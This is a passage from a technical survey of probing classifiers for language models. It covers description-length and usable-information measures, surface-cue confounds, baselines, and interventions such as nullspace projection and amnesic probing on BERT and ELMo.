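The theorem requires smooth activation functions, random starting weights and a limited prompt length. It also covers untrained networks, so mutual information cannot distinguish a trained network from its random starting point. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about five billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found no pair with the same hidden state. Their algorithm recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error from the hidden states at every position of one layer of GPT-2.

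They infer that if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". This is too broad, because a word's hidden state in a left-to-right model does not depend on later words. The proof also treats hidden states as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports no exact collisions, but it finds that the separation between states can shrink substantially with long contexts and heavily rounded weights. The theorem does not cover BERT, which processes text in both directions, so the original assumption is still unproven for that model.

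*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof to a model's next-token probabilities, which then also identify the whole prompt. Networks must therefore differ in how easily a probe can extract a property. Pimentel and colleagues had already recommended ease of extraction as the subject for future work, but they did not define it.

### Description length

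Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily a probe can extract labels from hidden states by counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. If a simple pattern relates the hidden states to the labels, the sender can use that pattern to send the labels in few bits. The total also includes the bits needed to convey the pattern, so a complicated probe adds more bits than a simple one.

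The online code includes this cost without sending the probe itself. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the probe's architecture, random seed and training procedure, then proceed in blocks:

1. Alice sends the first block of labels without any prediction, which costs log₂ K bits per label for K possible labels.
2. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block, which costs −log₂ q(t|r) bits for each correct label t.
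4. They repeat the last two steps until Bob has all the labels.

In an invented example, Alice has 800 singular or plural labels and sends them in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400. The first block takes 100 bits. If the probe's cross-entropy on the following blocks is 0.60, 0.40 and 0.25 bits per label, they take 60, 80 and 100 bits, for a total of 340. With another network's hidden states, the probe might learn more slowly, with cross-entropies of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.25. The total would then be 100 + 90 + 140 + 100 = 430 bits, although both probes have the same cross-entropy on the last block.

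Voita and Titov tested the code on ELMo with a two-layer MLP probe, using Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control task with random labels. They split the data into blocks ending at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 percent, with the endpoints roughly doubling up to 100 percent. Sending the labels without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| Hidden states | Accuracy, real task | Accuracy, control task | Code length, real task (kilobits) | Code length, control task (kilobits) |
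|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First LSTM layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second LSTM layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the random labels took far more bits to send. Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Across ten probe settings on the word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight, while code length was shorter for the real labels in all ten. Which of the two LSTM layers had the higher accuracy depended on the random seed, but their code lengths remained clearly different.

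A second method, the variational code, includes the description of the probe's weights directly in the code length. Less precise weights take fewer bits to describe, and training removes units that add more bits than they save. On the first LSTM layer, the probe for the real task kept 55 and 35 of the 1,000 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for the control task kept 272 and 260. The two codes gave similar results, so a pattern that a probe can learn from few examples also tends to need only a small probe to represent it.

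Code length also separates trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy does. Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random matrices. On another collection of texts, part-of-speech accuracy on the first layer was 97.8 percent with the trained weights and 95.7 percent with the random ones, while the online code length was 192 kilobits with the trained weights and 294 with the random ones. For phrase types, the code length was 570 kilobits for the trained layer and 1,081 for the random one, only slightly less than the 1,149 for the word vectors alone.

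### Information that a given kind of probe can use

Description length combines what a probe can achieve with how quickly it learns. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, leave out the speed of learning and restrict the kind of predictor. For a chosen family V, such as all linear probes, they define the remaining uncertainty as the lowest cross-entropy that any member can reach:

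H_V(T|R) = lowest average of −log₂ q(t|r) for any q in V

Usable information, or V-information, is the reduction from the best prediction without the hidden state:

I_V(R→T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. Linearly usable information can be very different from mutual information, as in the earlier invented example with plural states (0, 0) and (1, 1) and singular states (0, 1) and (1, 0). If all four states are equally common, they carry 1 bit of mutual information about number, but the linearly usable information is zero because the best linear probe gives every state a probability of 0.5. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same general point about properties that a network encodes in a highly non-linear form.

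Computation can therefore create usable information, although it can't create mutual information. Xu and colleagues compare this to decryption. An encrypted message and its plain text carry the same mutual information about the sender's plans, but a reader without the key can use only the plain text. Similarly, a layer raises the linearly usable information from 0 to 1 bit if it rearranges the four states so that a straight line separates plural from singular.

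Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to estimate for vectors with hundreds of dimensions. For simple families such as linear predictors, Xu and colleagues proved a high-probability bound on the estimation error that shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of examples. R², the share of variation explained by a linear regression, is a special case of usable information, apart from a scaling factor.

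### Subtracting what the word already gives away

A fair comparison with a baseline is harder with usable information. Suppose a layer encodes parts of speech only for ambiguous words such as "love", and nothing about the rest. A probe on this layer would do worse than one on static word vectors, because most words are unambiguous, and subtracting the two scores would suggest that the layer contributes nothing. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this by giving the probe both sets of vectors. With B for the static vector, they measure

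performance on [B; R] − performance on [B; 0]

where [B; R] is the two vectors joined together and 0 is a vector of zeros. The hidden state then only has to supply what the static vector lacks. For mutual information, this would make no difference, because the hidden state already identifies the word. A linear probe may be unable to recover the word from a deep layer, so here it does.

Accuracy and code length both favour ELMo's first LSTM layer for part of speech, but Hewitt and Liang left open whether this is because the word is easier to recognise there. Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to settle the question. With separate linear probes, the first layer gave 0.20 bits more than the static word vectors and the second gave 0.16. Conditional probing changed these figures to 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the first layer's advantage disappeared. For dependency labels, the first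 layer kept most of its advantage (1.00 against 0.87 bits). In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information that the word vectors lack persisted into much deeper layers than the simple comparison had indicated. Results for names and sentiment did not change.

A gain in bits is still hard to judge without knowing how much there was to gain. Hou and Sachan (2021), in *Bird's Eye*, addressed this for whole syntax trees by placing their estimate of mutual information on a scale from 0, for random vectors, to 1, for the tree's own vectors. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, instead takes both ends of the scale from the network's input. The floor is the best prediction from a chosen simple part of the input, and the ceiling is the best prediction from all of it. The normalised score is

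U = (probe's R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The data processing inequality implies that no probe can exceed the true upper bound, so that bound can serve as a reference point. The same inequality makes mutual information useless for comparing networks.

Garg tested the scale on small transformers that combine estimates from several simulated studies. To weight the studies correctly, a network has to infer how much their true effects vary. A probe predicted the logarithm of the total weight with an R² of 0.64 on familiar data and 0.40 on data where sampling noise dominated. The gain from conditional probing also fell by about half. However, the ceiling dropped from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. On the normalised scale, the probe scored 0.78 on the familiar data and 0.82 on the noisier data. The noisier data was less informative, but the network extracted about the same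 share of what was available, so the lower R² does not indicate a worse representation. In most real tasks, researchers can only estimate the ceiling, and an estimate that is too low makes U too high.

### Accuracy against complexity

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) train many probes, rather than choosing one probe or one family, and plot their accuracy against their complexity. They keep each probe for which no other is both simpler and more accurate. These probes form a curve called the Pareto frontier, and the area under it summarises how good the hidden states are across all levels of probe complexity.

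Pimentel and colleagues' results show why simplicity alone is a poor guide. When they measured complexity by one measure of the size of a linear probe's weights, one-hot vectors gave better part-of-speech accuracy than BERT at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. A very simple probe can use little besides the identity of the word, which one-hot vectors encode directly. Pimentel and colleagues partly blamed the task, since a lookup table was already 86 percent accurate for English parts of speech.

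They therefore also tested full dependency parsing, in which the probe must find the head of every word. For this task, they measured complexity by how well the same kind of probe could memorise shuffled labels in its training data. The area was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText in English, and 0.45 and 0.35 respectively in Basque. fastText scored slightly higher only in Marathi (0.27 against 0.25), which had a very small training set.

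The curve still depends on how complexity is defined. A limit on the rank of the weight matrix rules out some functions, while a penalty on large weights only makes them less likely. Pimentel and colleagues raised a similar objection to description length. The variational code needs a prior (initial assumptions about which weights are likely), and a researcher can choose one that makes a favoured probe look simple.

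### Has the dispute been settled?

Zhu and Rudzicz defended Hewitt and Liang's original question. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, rearranged the equation behind the bigger-probe argument:

H_q(T|R) = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL(p‖q)

A low cross-entropy can come from informative hidden states or from a probe that has learned the task well. If H(T) is 1 bit, a probe would have a cross-entropy of 0.25 bits on hidden states with 0.80 bits of information if its divergence were 0.05, or on hidden states with 0.95 bits if its divergence were 0.20. The two explanations are therefore distinct, as Hewitt and Liang had supposed. But the divergence can only add to the loss, so improving the probe never makes the hidden states appear to contain more information than they do.

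Zhu and Rudzicz also argued that control tasks and control functions are equivalent. If researchers measure both by cross-entropy, the error in each is the probe's divergence on the real task minus its divergence on the control. When the randomisation is perfect, meaning that the control labels are independent of the hidden states, the two measures differ only by terms that don't involve the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang's labels are not independent of the hidden states, because each word always has the same label and the hidden state helps to identify the word. Pimentel and colleagues' control functions also keep the word's identity instead of randomising it. The proof therefore applies to idealised versions of both methods.

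The experiments also provide weak support. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between selectivity and gain was 0.16 in English, 0.14 in Spanish and 0.09 in French. Zhu and Rudzicz described this as high agreement because it was similar to the correlations between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.18. But correlations this low suggest that the choice of criterion often changes which probe looks best.

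Pimentel later revised his own position. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, called the earlier conclusion unintuitive and traced it to the assumption of unlimited data. They replaced the perfect probe with a learner that starts with no knowledge of the task and has seen N labelled examples:

I_N(R→T) = H_N(T) − H_N(T|R)

Bayesian mutual information is the learner's cross-entropy on new data without the hidden state, minus its cross-entropy with the hidden state. It is zero before the learner has seen any data. With unlimited data, it approaches ordinary mutual information if the learner can represent the true probabilities, and usable information if it can't. With a finite amount of data, it can be negative, and processing the input can raise it. On English dependency labels, it was negative for BERT and its relatives when there was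 little data, because the probe overfitted their large vectors, but it stayed positive for fastText.

Pimentel and Cotterell plot this quantity for increasing amounts of data. The online code adds up losses along the same kind of learning curve, but its total grows with the dataset, which they consider a disadvantage. This growth matters little when comparing hidden states on one fixed dataset.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that both sides of the debate now accept that the amount of information is separate from the ease of extracting it. They still disagree about how to define ease. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of probe family as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property, and say that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing". Pimentel and Cotterell consider it arbitrary to allow only linear probes, and limit the amount of data instead.

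The two definitions can give opposite answers. A linear probe with unlimited data can extract everything that a one-hot vector reveals about part of speech, but it learns nothing about a word until that word appears in its training data. One-hot vectors therefore score well on linearly usable information and badly on a learning curve. The four-state code for singular and plural scores badly on linearly usable information but can score well on a learning curve, because no linear probe can decode it but a small MLP could learn it from a few examples.

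## Could the probe be reading surface cues?

A probe learns whatever predicts the labels in its training data. This may be the property the researcher has in mind, or a simpler feature of the sentences that usually accompanies it. Selectivity and code length don't rule out the simpler feature, because it is also a real pattern, which a small probe can learn from few examples while still doing badly on random labels.

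For number agreement, the obvious surface cue is the number of the noun nearest the verb. Suppose a researcher tests a probe on 1,000 sentences, and in 100 of them the nearest noun is an attractor, so its number differs from the subject's. A probe that has learned only to read the nearest noun's number will be 90 percent accurate overall but wrong on all 100 of those sentences. Hidden states can make this cue easy to find. In the LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied, the short-range units switch to the number of the latest noun.

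Overall accuracy can't reveal the problem. A probe that scores 100 percent on the 900 easy sentences and 20 percent on the 100 hard ones has an overall accuracy of 92 percent, and so does a probe that scores 92 percent on both groups. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy for each group separately.

A probe trained and tested only on sentences with attractors can still use the nearest noun as a cue, by predicting the opposite of its number. This is why a lookup table that used only the last token did so well in the Pythia experiment. If the nearest noun has the same number as the subject in exactly half of the sentences, its number doesn't help predict the subject's.

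### Neighbouring words inside the hidden state

Researchers often give a probe only one word's hidden state, assuming this prevents it from using information from the rest of the sentence. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, tested how much of that information the hidden state still contains. They trained MLP probes with 64 hidden units to identify a nearby word from a single hidden state, choosing among 8,282 words. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

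| Word to identify | ELMo, word vectors | ELMo, first LSTM layer | BERT, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next word | 12.1 | 43.7 | 62.3 |
| Previous word | 11.3 | 43.9 | 51.2 |
| Two words away | 7.6 | 21.5 | 24.2 |
| Three words away | 5.6 | 12.8 | 14.7 |

These figures probably understate how much information is available. A probe that can't identify the exact neighbour may still recover a similar word, such as another form of the same verb, which would often be just as useful for a grammatical task.

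Kunz and Kuhlmann proposed the "context-only hypothesis" that a probe uses only the identities of the neighbouring words. They argued that anyone who claims to have found linguistic structure should be able to reject this hypothesis, and that the usual baselines can't rule it out. Random word vectors and control tasks measure memorisation, while static word vectors contain no information about the neighbours in a particular sentence. An untrained network's vectors do contain this information, but a trained network may store it in a form that is easier for the probe to use.

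This last point limits what we can conclude from Zhang and Bowman's neighbour probes. Those probes ruled out the explanation that trained LSTMs have an advantage because they keep a better record of the exact words. But a trained network could still discard the exact word and keep its general type, for example that the previous word was a determiner. A part-of-speech probe could use that to predict the current word's part of speech even if the network had not worked it out.

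Limiting the probe's training data didn't rule out surface cues either. If BERT's sixth layer encodes dependencies more directly than its initial word vectors do, its advantage should be greatest when the probe has few examples to learn from. But Kunz and Kuhlmann found that, for dependency labels, the initial vectors gave better accuracy with up to 1,024 training examples, and the sixth layer did better only with more. A brief error analysis suggested that the probe first learned simple cues, such as the link between "the" and a noun, which are easier to learn when the word itself is easy to recognise.

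The number of dimensions also affected these comparisons. ELMo's word vectors have half as many dimensions as its LSTM layers, and at first they did worse. When the researchers joined each word vector to a copy of itself, which adds no information, the duplicated vectors beat the first LSTM layer until the probe had seen about 2,000 examples. With all the data, the duplicated vectors scored 72.9 percent and the LSTM layer scored 85.7 percent. Comparing learning curves for vectors of different sizes is therefore risky.

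Kunz and Kuhlmann offered another explanation for the order in which properties seem to emerge across layers. In BERT, a word's immediate neighbours were easiest to identify in layers 2 and 3, and words two or three steps away in layers 5 and 6. Part of speech depends mostly on the word and its immediate neighbours, while syntactic relations often need a wider context. Probes could therefore find parts of speech in lower layers and relations in higher ones even if no layer computed either.

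The context-only hypothesis is most plausible for local properties like these. It is harder to apply to a subject six words before its verb, since the probe rarely identified the right word even three words away. Neither the control tasks nor the neighbour probes can show which information a successful probe uses, so the hypothesis remains possible and researchers have to test it separately for each property.

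### When the cue and the property are both present

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use a cue even when the hidden state also contains the property in a perfectly usable form and the cue adds nothing to accuracy.

The reason is that training does more than make the probe's answers correct. If a flat boundary can separate the data, a logistic-regression probe trained for long enough approaches the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance to the closest training examples. Using the cue can increase this distance. In an invented example, a hidden state has two numbers, one for the subject and one for the nearest noun, with positive values meaning "plural". The plural training states are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the singular ones are (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The subject's number alone is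 enough to classify all four correctly.

- A probe that uses only the subject has weights (1, 0). The closest states are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), at a distance of 1 from the boundary.
- A probe that gives equal weight to both has weights (0.71, 0.71). All four states are then at a distance of about 1.41.

Training yields the second probe, although both are 100 percent accurate. For a new sentence with the state (1, −2), where the subject is plural and the nearest noun is singular, this probe predicts "singular".

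This can happen even if the cue is wrong for some states. Here it is wrong for (3, −1) and (−3, 1), but these states are far enough from the boundary that the probe can lose some distance there. The proof requires only that the cue is right for the examples closest to the ideal probe's boundary. It assumes that the property and the cue occupy separate dimensions, which should make it especially easy for a probe to use only the property.

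Kumar and colleagues then tested what happens when the property is absent. They used MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs where the task is to tell whether the second sentence contradicts the first. Contradictions often contain negation words such as "no" and "never". They trained RoBERTa on this task only on examples without such words, so it would have no reason to represent negation for the task. They then froze the model and trained a probe to detect negation.

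The result depended on the probe's training data. The researchers varied κ, the share of examples in which the contradiction and negation labels agree, meaning that a contradiction contains a negation word or a non-contradiction lacks one. At κ = 0.5, the two labels are unrelated and the probe scored about 50 percent, which suggests that the negation feature was missing. The probe's accuracy rose with κ. At κ = 0.8, a probe that detects contradiction perfectly and detects nothing else would be right about negation in 80 percent of examples.

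A correlated cue also inflates the probe's accuracy when the hidden states do contain the property. In one such test, accuracy was about 94.5 percent at κ = 0.5 and rose as the correlation increased.

To measure reliance on a cue, Kumar and colleagues proposed a spuriousness score based on the minority group, the examples in which cue and property disagree:

ψ = |1 − Acc(minority) / Acc*(minority)|

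Here Acc is the accuracy of the probe under test, and Acc* is the accuracy of a comparison probe that could not learn the cue. Researchers can train the comparison probe on examples in which the cue always has the same value. In the agreement example, the minority group is the 100 sentences whose nearest noun is an attractor. If the comparison probe is right on 90 percent of them and the probe under test on 60 percent, ψ is 1 − 0.60/0.90 = 0.33. A probe that reads only the nearest noun has ψ = 1. The score works only for cues the researcher has thought of and labelled.

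### Tests that separate a rule from a cue

A broader approach is to test the probe on data where likely cues no longer work. Each kind of transfer test removes different ones:

- Held-out words prevent the probe from using a remembered list. Conneau and colleagues did this for subject number.
- Nonsense sentences remove clues from meaning, as in the "Jabberwocky" tests of syntax trees.
- Unseen constructions remove cues tied to one sentence pattern, such as a verb that always comes fourth.
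- Unseen languages remove almost all familiar words and many habits of word order. The English grammaticality probes of Wang, Qiu and colleagues partly passed this test.

If the probe still succeeds when a test removes a surface cue, that is strong evidence that it wasn't relying on that cue, but it may be using another. For example, a multilingual model could represent shuffled or missing words as unusual in any language. Failure is harder to interpret, because the probe may have learned the cue even though the hidden states also contain the rule. To find out whether they do, the researcher has to retrain the probe on data in which only the rule predicts the labels.

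Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, built this distinction into a set of tasks called the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS). They fine-tuned whole models, training the network's own weights further on a new task, rather than probing frozen states. But the problem is the same as for a probe, since the training data fit two explanations and the learner has to pick one.

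MSGS pairs each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features, making 20 tasks. One linguistic feature is whether the main verb is in the "-ing" form, which is true of "Cats who eat mice are purring" but not "Cats who are eating mice purr". One surface feature is whether the sentence contains "the". In the task that combines them, every training sentence labeled 1 has both features, and every training sentence labeled 0 has neither. In the test sentences, the two features no longer occur together. For example, "These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children" has an "-ing" main verb but no "the".

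The test sentences also come from different templates than the training sentences, and in tasks that depend on particular words, such as irregular past tenses, the crucial test words don't appear in training. A model therefore can't succeed by recognising a template or word from training.

Warstadt and colleagues measured a model's preference as the correlation between its answers and the linguistic labels on these test sentences. A score of 1 means the model always followed the linguistic feature, and −1 means it always followed the surface one. When both labels are equally common and the model chooses them equally often, the score is twice the accuracy minus 1, so 80 percent accuracy gives 0.6.

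Separate control tasks tested whether a model could learn each feature when the labels were unambiguous. The comparison included only models that passed the controls for both features, since a model can't use a feature that it doesn't represent.

The researchers trained 12 RoBERTa models on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the published model, which was trained on about 30 billion. Models with little training already represented the linguistic features well enough to pass the controls, but they relied mostly on the surface features when the data were ambiguous. Only the published model used the linguistic feature with some regularity.

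A further experiment replaced 0.1, 0.3 or 1 percent of the ambiguous training sentences with ones that supported only the linguistic feature. Models with more pretraining generally needed fewer of these sentences to switch to that feature. The published model needed few or none.

These results explain how two probing studies of the same network can disagree. A probe trained on ambiguous sentences may learn the surface cue and fail on sentences with attractors, while a probe trained on balanced sentences succeeds. The second probe's success shows that the property can be extracted from the network, even though the cue was easier for the first probe to learn.

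### Baselines that see only the text

Researchers can't list every surface cue in advance, but they can train an ordinary classifier on the same sentences and labels, without giving it access to the network. If this classifier is as accurate as the probe, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the network contributes anything beyond what is in the text.

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) used three such baselines in *Structured but Silent*. They asked whether a language model's hidden states, before the model starts to answer, encode what a user's request requires. They labelled requests by three yes-or-no properties: whether the answer needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether the request changes something, such as a booking. They trained a separate logistic regression probe for each property, using 1,600 requests.

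One baseline used counts of words and word pairs, and another added short sequences of letters. The third used sentence vectors from E5, a separate model. The table gives the percentage of requests for which all three predictions were right, with Llama 3.1 8B as the probed model.

| Method | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama's hidden states | 94.0 | 60.5 |
| Word counts | 83.3 | 38.6 |
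| Words and letter sequences | 86.0 | 35.9 |
| Sentence vectors | 84.1 | 37.3 |

The probe's score of 94.0 percent is far above the 12.5 percent expected from random guessing, but much closer to the 83.3 percent achieved using word counts. The researchers had tried to remove some surface cues. About half of the training requests came in groups of eight on the same scenario, one for each combination of labels, so that the probe could not infer the labels from the topic. The other half came mostly from existing test collections, some of which had their own style and were associated with particular labels.

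The 220 misleading requests contained wording that suggested a wrong label. One was a question about how many cables were listed in a report called "Current Stock". The title suggests a need to check live inventory, but the request included the number, so no lookup was necessary. On requests designed to mislead about processing, both word-based classifiers were right 44.3 percent of the time, which is below chance, while Llama's probe was right 67.1 percent of the time. The pattern was similar for Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models, whose probes scored between 58 and 62 percent on the whole misleading set.

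The probes therefore used something that the baselines lacked, but their steep drop suggests that they also used misleading cues. Choo and colleagues caution that language models wrote and screened the misleading requests, so the set is a targeted test, not a full measure of robustness. The comparison covers only three text-only classifiers, and a larger one might close some of the gap.

### Baselines that see only the output

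When a probe predicts something about the model's own answer, such as whether it is correct, another baseline is the best prediction that can be made from the output alone. People often take a successful probe as evidence that the model encodes information that its output doesn't reveal. The probe supports that claim only if it beats this baseline in a fair comparison.

Choo and colleagues also asked the four models to label the requests themselves, with the definitions and four examples in the prompt. The models got all three labels right for 54 to 69 percent of ordinary requests, compared with 92.5 to 94.8 percent for the probes. But the probes had learned from 1,600 labelled requests, so part of the gap may come from that training. The researchers accept that other prompts or further training might let the models give the same labels as the probes.

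The size of a probe's advantage also depends on how researchers read the output. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, used 50 questions with known answers to find a direction in the hidden states that separates right answers from wrong ones. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state of the wrong answers from the hidden state of the right one, then averaged these differences. They then scored each new answer by the dot product of its hidden state and this direction. On science questions, this method raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B from 48 to 80 percent.

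The 48 percent came from presenting each answer separately and picking the one with the highest probability under the model, adjusted for length. An answer's wording affects this probability, so the method can miss information that the output would reveal in another format, such as listing all the options with letters and comparing the letters' probabilities. Without a test in such a format, the 32-point gain doesn't establish that the information was missing from the output.

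The gains were largest, at 38 to 52 points across five models, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. But they depended on computing the direction from 50 example questions taken from TruthfulQA itself. With a direction computed from science questions, the three smallest models gained only 5 to 13 points. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models represent different kinds of correctness separately. A cue specific to TruthfulQA, such as the style of its right answers, could produce the same pattern. The direction also failed to help with answers the model wrote itself. When it was used to choose among five such answers to trivia questions, accuracy was 35.3 percent, compared with 36.0 percent for the model's default answer. The researchers attribute this to the difference in format between these answers and the short ones in the examples.

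Other 2026 studies measured how much hidden states add to a strong baseline. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the share of correct answers was 62.2, 33.3 and 19.5 percent in three categories of question, so the category alone predicted correctness well. A probe on the hidden states beat the strongest prompt-based baseline by only 2.4 percentage points, which was within the noise.

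A small gain can also mean that the baseline left little room for improvement. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states to a predictor based on the output of Qwen and Llama models. On a task about whether identifiers existed in a fixed knowledge base, the AUC rose by 0.0016 for Qwen and 0.0040 for Llama. But for Qwen, the identifier alone was enough for an AUC of 0.98, so almost no improvement was possible. On multiple-choice questions, where the baseline was weaker, the gains were 0.029 and 0.060.

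*Revealing economic facts* (2025) trained a linear model on a language model's hidden states, using a few dozen labelled examples. The linear model often estimated economic statistics better than the language model did in its written answers, especially for less common statistics. This held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

Written answers are a limited baseline, though, because a model's output also includes a score for every possible next token. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked image-processing models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture contained a blue sphere. The scores for "Yes" and "No" mainly contained information that affected the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the image. Linear probes given more of the top scores could also reliably predict the sphere's size and material,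 which the question had not mentioned. A probe that beats the written answer may therefore have found information that was available in the output scores.

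## Does the network use what the probe finds?

Even if a probe extracts the subject's number rather than relying on a surface cue, the network may ignore that information when it performs its own task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training networks on a task in which the probed property could not help.

The task was natural language inference, where a network classifies whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers started with 392,702 training pairs from MultiNLI and kept only the 102,452 in which both sentences had a singular subject. The subject's number was then the same in every example, so it could not help a network predict the correct answer. For comparison, they trained other networks on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs.

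They then used an MLP probe to predict subject number from each network's sentence vectors. For an LSTM that used its last hidden state as the sentence vector, the probe was 81.5 percent accurate when the LSTM had been trained on ordinary pairs and 78.9 percent accurate when it had been trained only on pairs with singular subjects. For an LSTM that instead took the largest value of each unit across the sentence, the figures were 78.6 and 79.5 percent. The two accuracies were about as close for tense and object number.

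Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the first LSTM on the full dataset from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 74.6 to 63.0 percent on tense and from 71.8 to 67.5 percent on subject number, still above the 50 percent expected by chance. In artificial strings, a probe could even detect a letter that the researchers had inserted at random and the task didn't involve.

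Some plural subjects probably remained in the restricted data, because the rule that selected sentences with singular subjects agreed with the probing labels on only 88 percent of subjects. Other nouns could also be plural, which might have led the networks to represent number in general. But probe accuracy hardly changed when subject number became almost useless for the task, so high accuracy is poor evidence that a network needs subject number.

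Comparing models doesn't settle the question either, as the study of syntax trees in 32 models showed, so researchers intervene on a single network.

### Removing a property one direction at a time

The simplest intervention is to remove the property. Iterative nullspace projection, which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this with a series of linear probes:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the hidden states. Call its weight vector w.
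2. Subtract from every hidden state the part that lies along w:

   h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

   where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The dot product w · h′ is now zero for every state, so this probe gives them all the same prediction.
3. Train a new probe on the changed states and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

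The invented probe from earlier had weights w = (2, −1) and no constant. For the state (1.0, 0.5), which it classified as plural, w · h is 1.5 and ‖w‖² is 5, so the method subtracts 0.3 × (2, −1) and leaves (0.4, 0.8). The state (0.2, 1.4), which the probe classified as singular, becomes (0.6, 1.2). The probe now gives both states a probability of 0.5.

The two new states still differ, however. If singular states generally ended up farther from zero than plural ones, a second probe could use that difference, so one round of removal may not be enough. In this example, a second round would reduce both states to (0, 0) and destroy everything else they contained. Removing too many directions in a real network can also destroy other information.

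### What BERT loses without each property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used nullspace projection to find out which properties BERT uses to predict words. They removed a property from the last layer's hidden states and passed the changed states to the part of BERT that outputs words. If BERT uses the property at this point, its predictions should get worse.

Any damage to the hidden states could have this effect, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions. The table shows the results in percent. Before any removal, BERT output the correct word about 94 percent of the time, which is high because the word was in the input.

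| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Correct words, random directions removed | Correct words, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 585 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 264 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Entity type | 133 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
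| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The clearest evidence that BERT uses what a probe finds is for the coarser part-of-speech labels. Removing them reduced BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 or 5 points for removing random directions. Removing phrase boundaries did not reduce accuracy, although probes could predict them with 83 to 85 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for always guessing the most common label. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, but the experiment only tests what happens after the last layer.

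The 87-point drop for dependency labels is hard to interpret. Each round removed one direction per label, so 18 rounds with 41 labels removed 738 directions from a hidden state with 768 dimensions. Removing random directions was almost as damaging, so most of the drop could have come from destroying nearly the whole state.

A second control supports this explanation. The researchers gave BERT the correct label of each word as an extra input and retrained the output step. Accuracy rose to 97.3 percent with the coarser part-of-speech labels, so the labels were enough to restore the lost accuracy. It reached only 73.8 percent with dependency labels, so the removal must also have deleted other useful information.

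The researchers repeated the experiment with the word hidden from BERT, as in its original training. Accuracy was 57.0 percent before any removal. It fell to 33.3 percent when they removed the directions used to predict the coarser part-of-speech labels, and to 54.6 percent when they instead removed the same number of random directions. For dependency labels, accuracy was 4.7 percent in both cases, because the method had now removed every direction.

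Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was only 0.09. Six cases are too few to show that the two are unrelated in general, but the result for phrase boundaries shows that a property can be easy to extract from a layer and still be unnecessary for the step that follows.

### Erasing a property in one step

Nullspace projection often removes many more directions than necessary. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average hidden state. This holds for any convex loss, including the cross-entropy used to train most probes.

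One half of the proof shows that, under a convex loss, a linear predictor gains nothing from the hidden states if singular and plural states have the same average. A linear predictor's output for the average state of a class equals the average of its outputs for that class. Because the loss is convex, the average loss over the class is at least as high as the loss on this average output. If both classes have the same average state, they also have the same average output, so guessing that output every time would do at least as well as the predictor.

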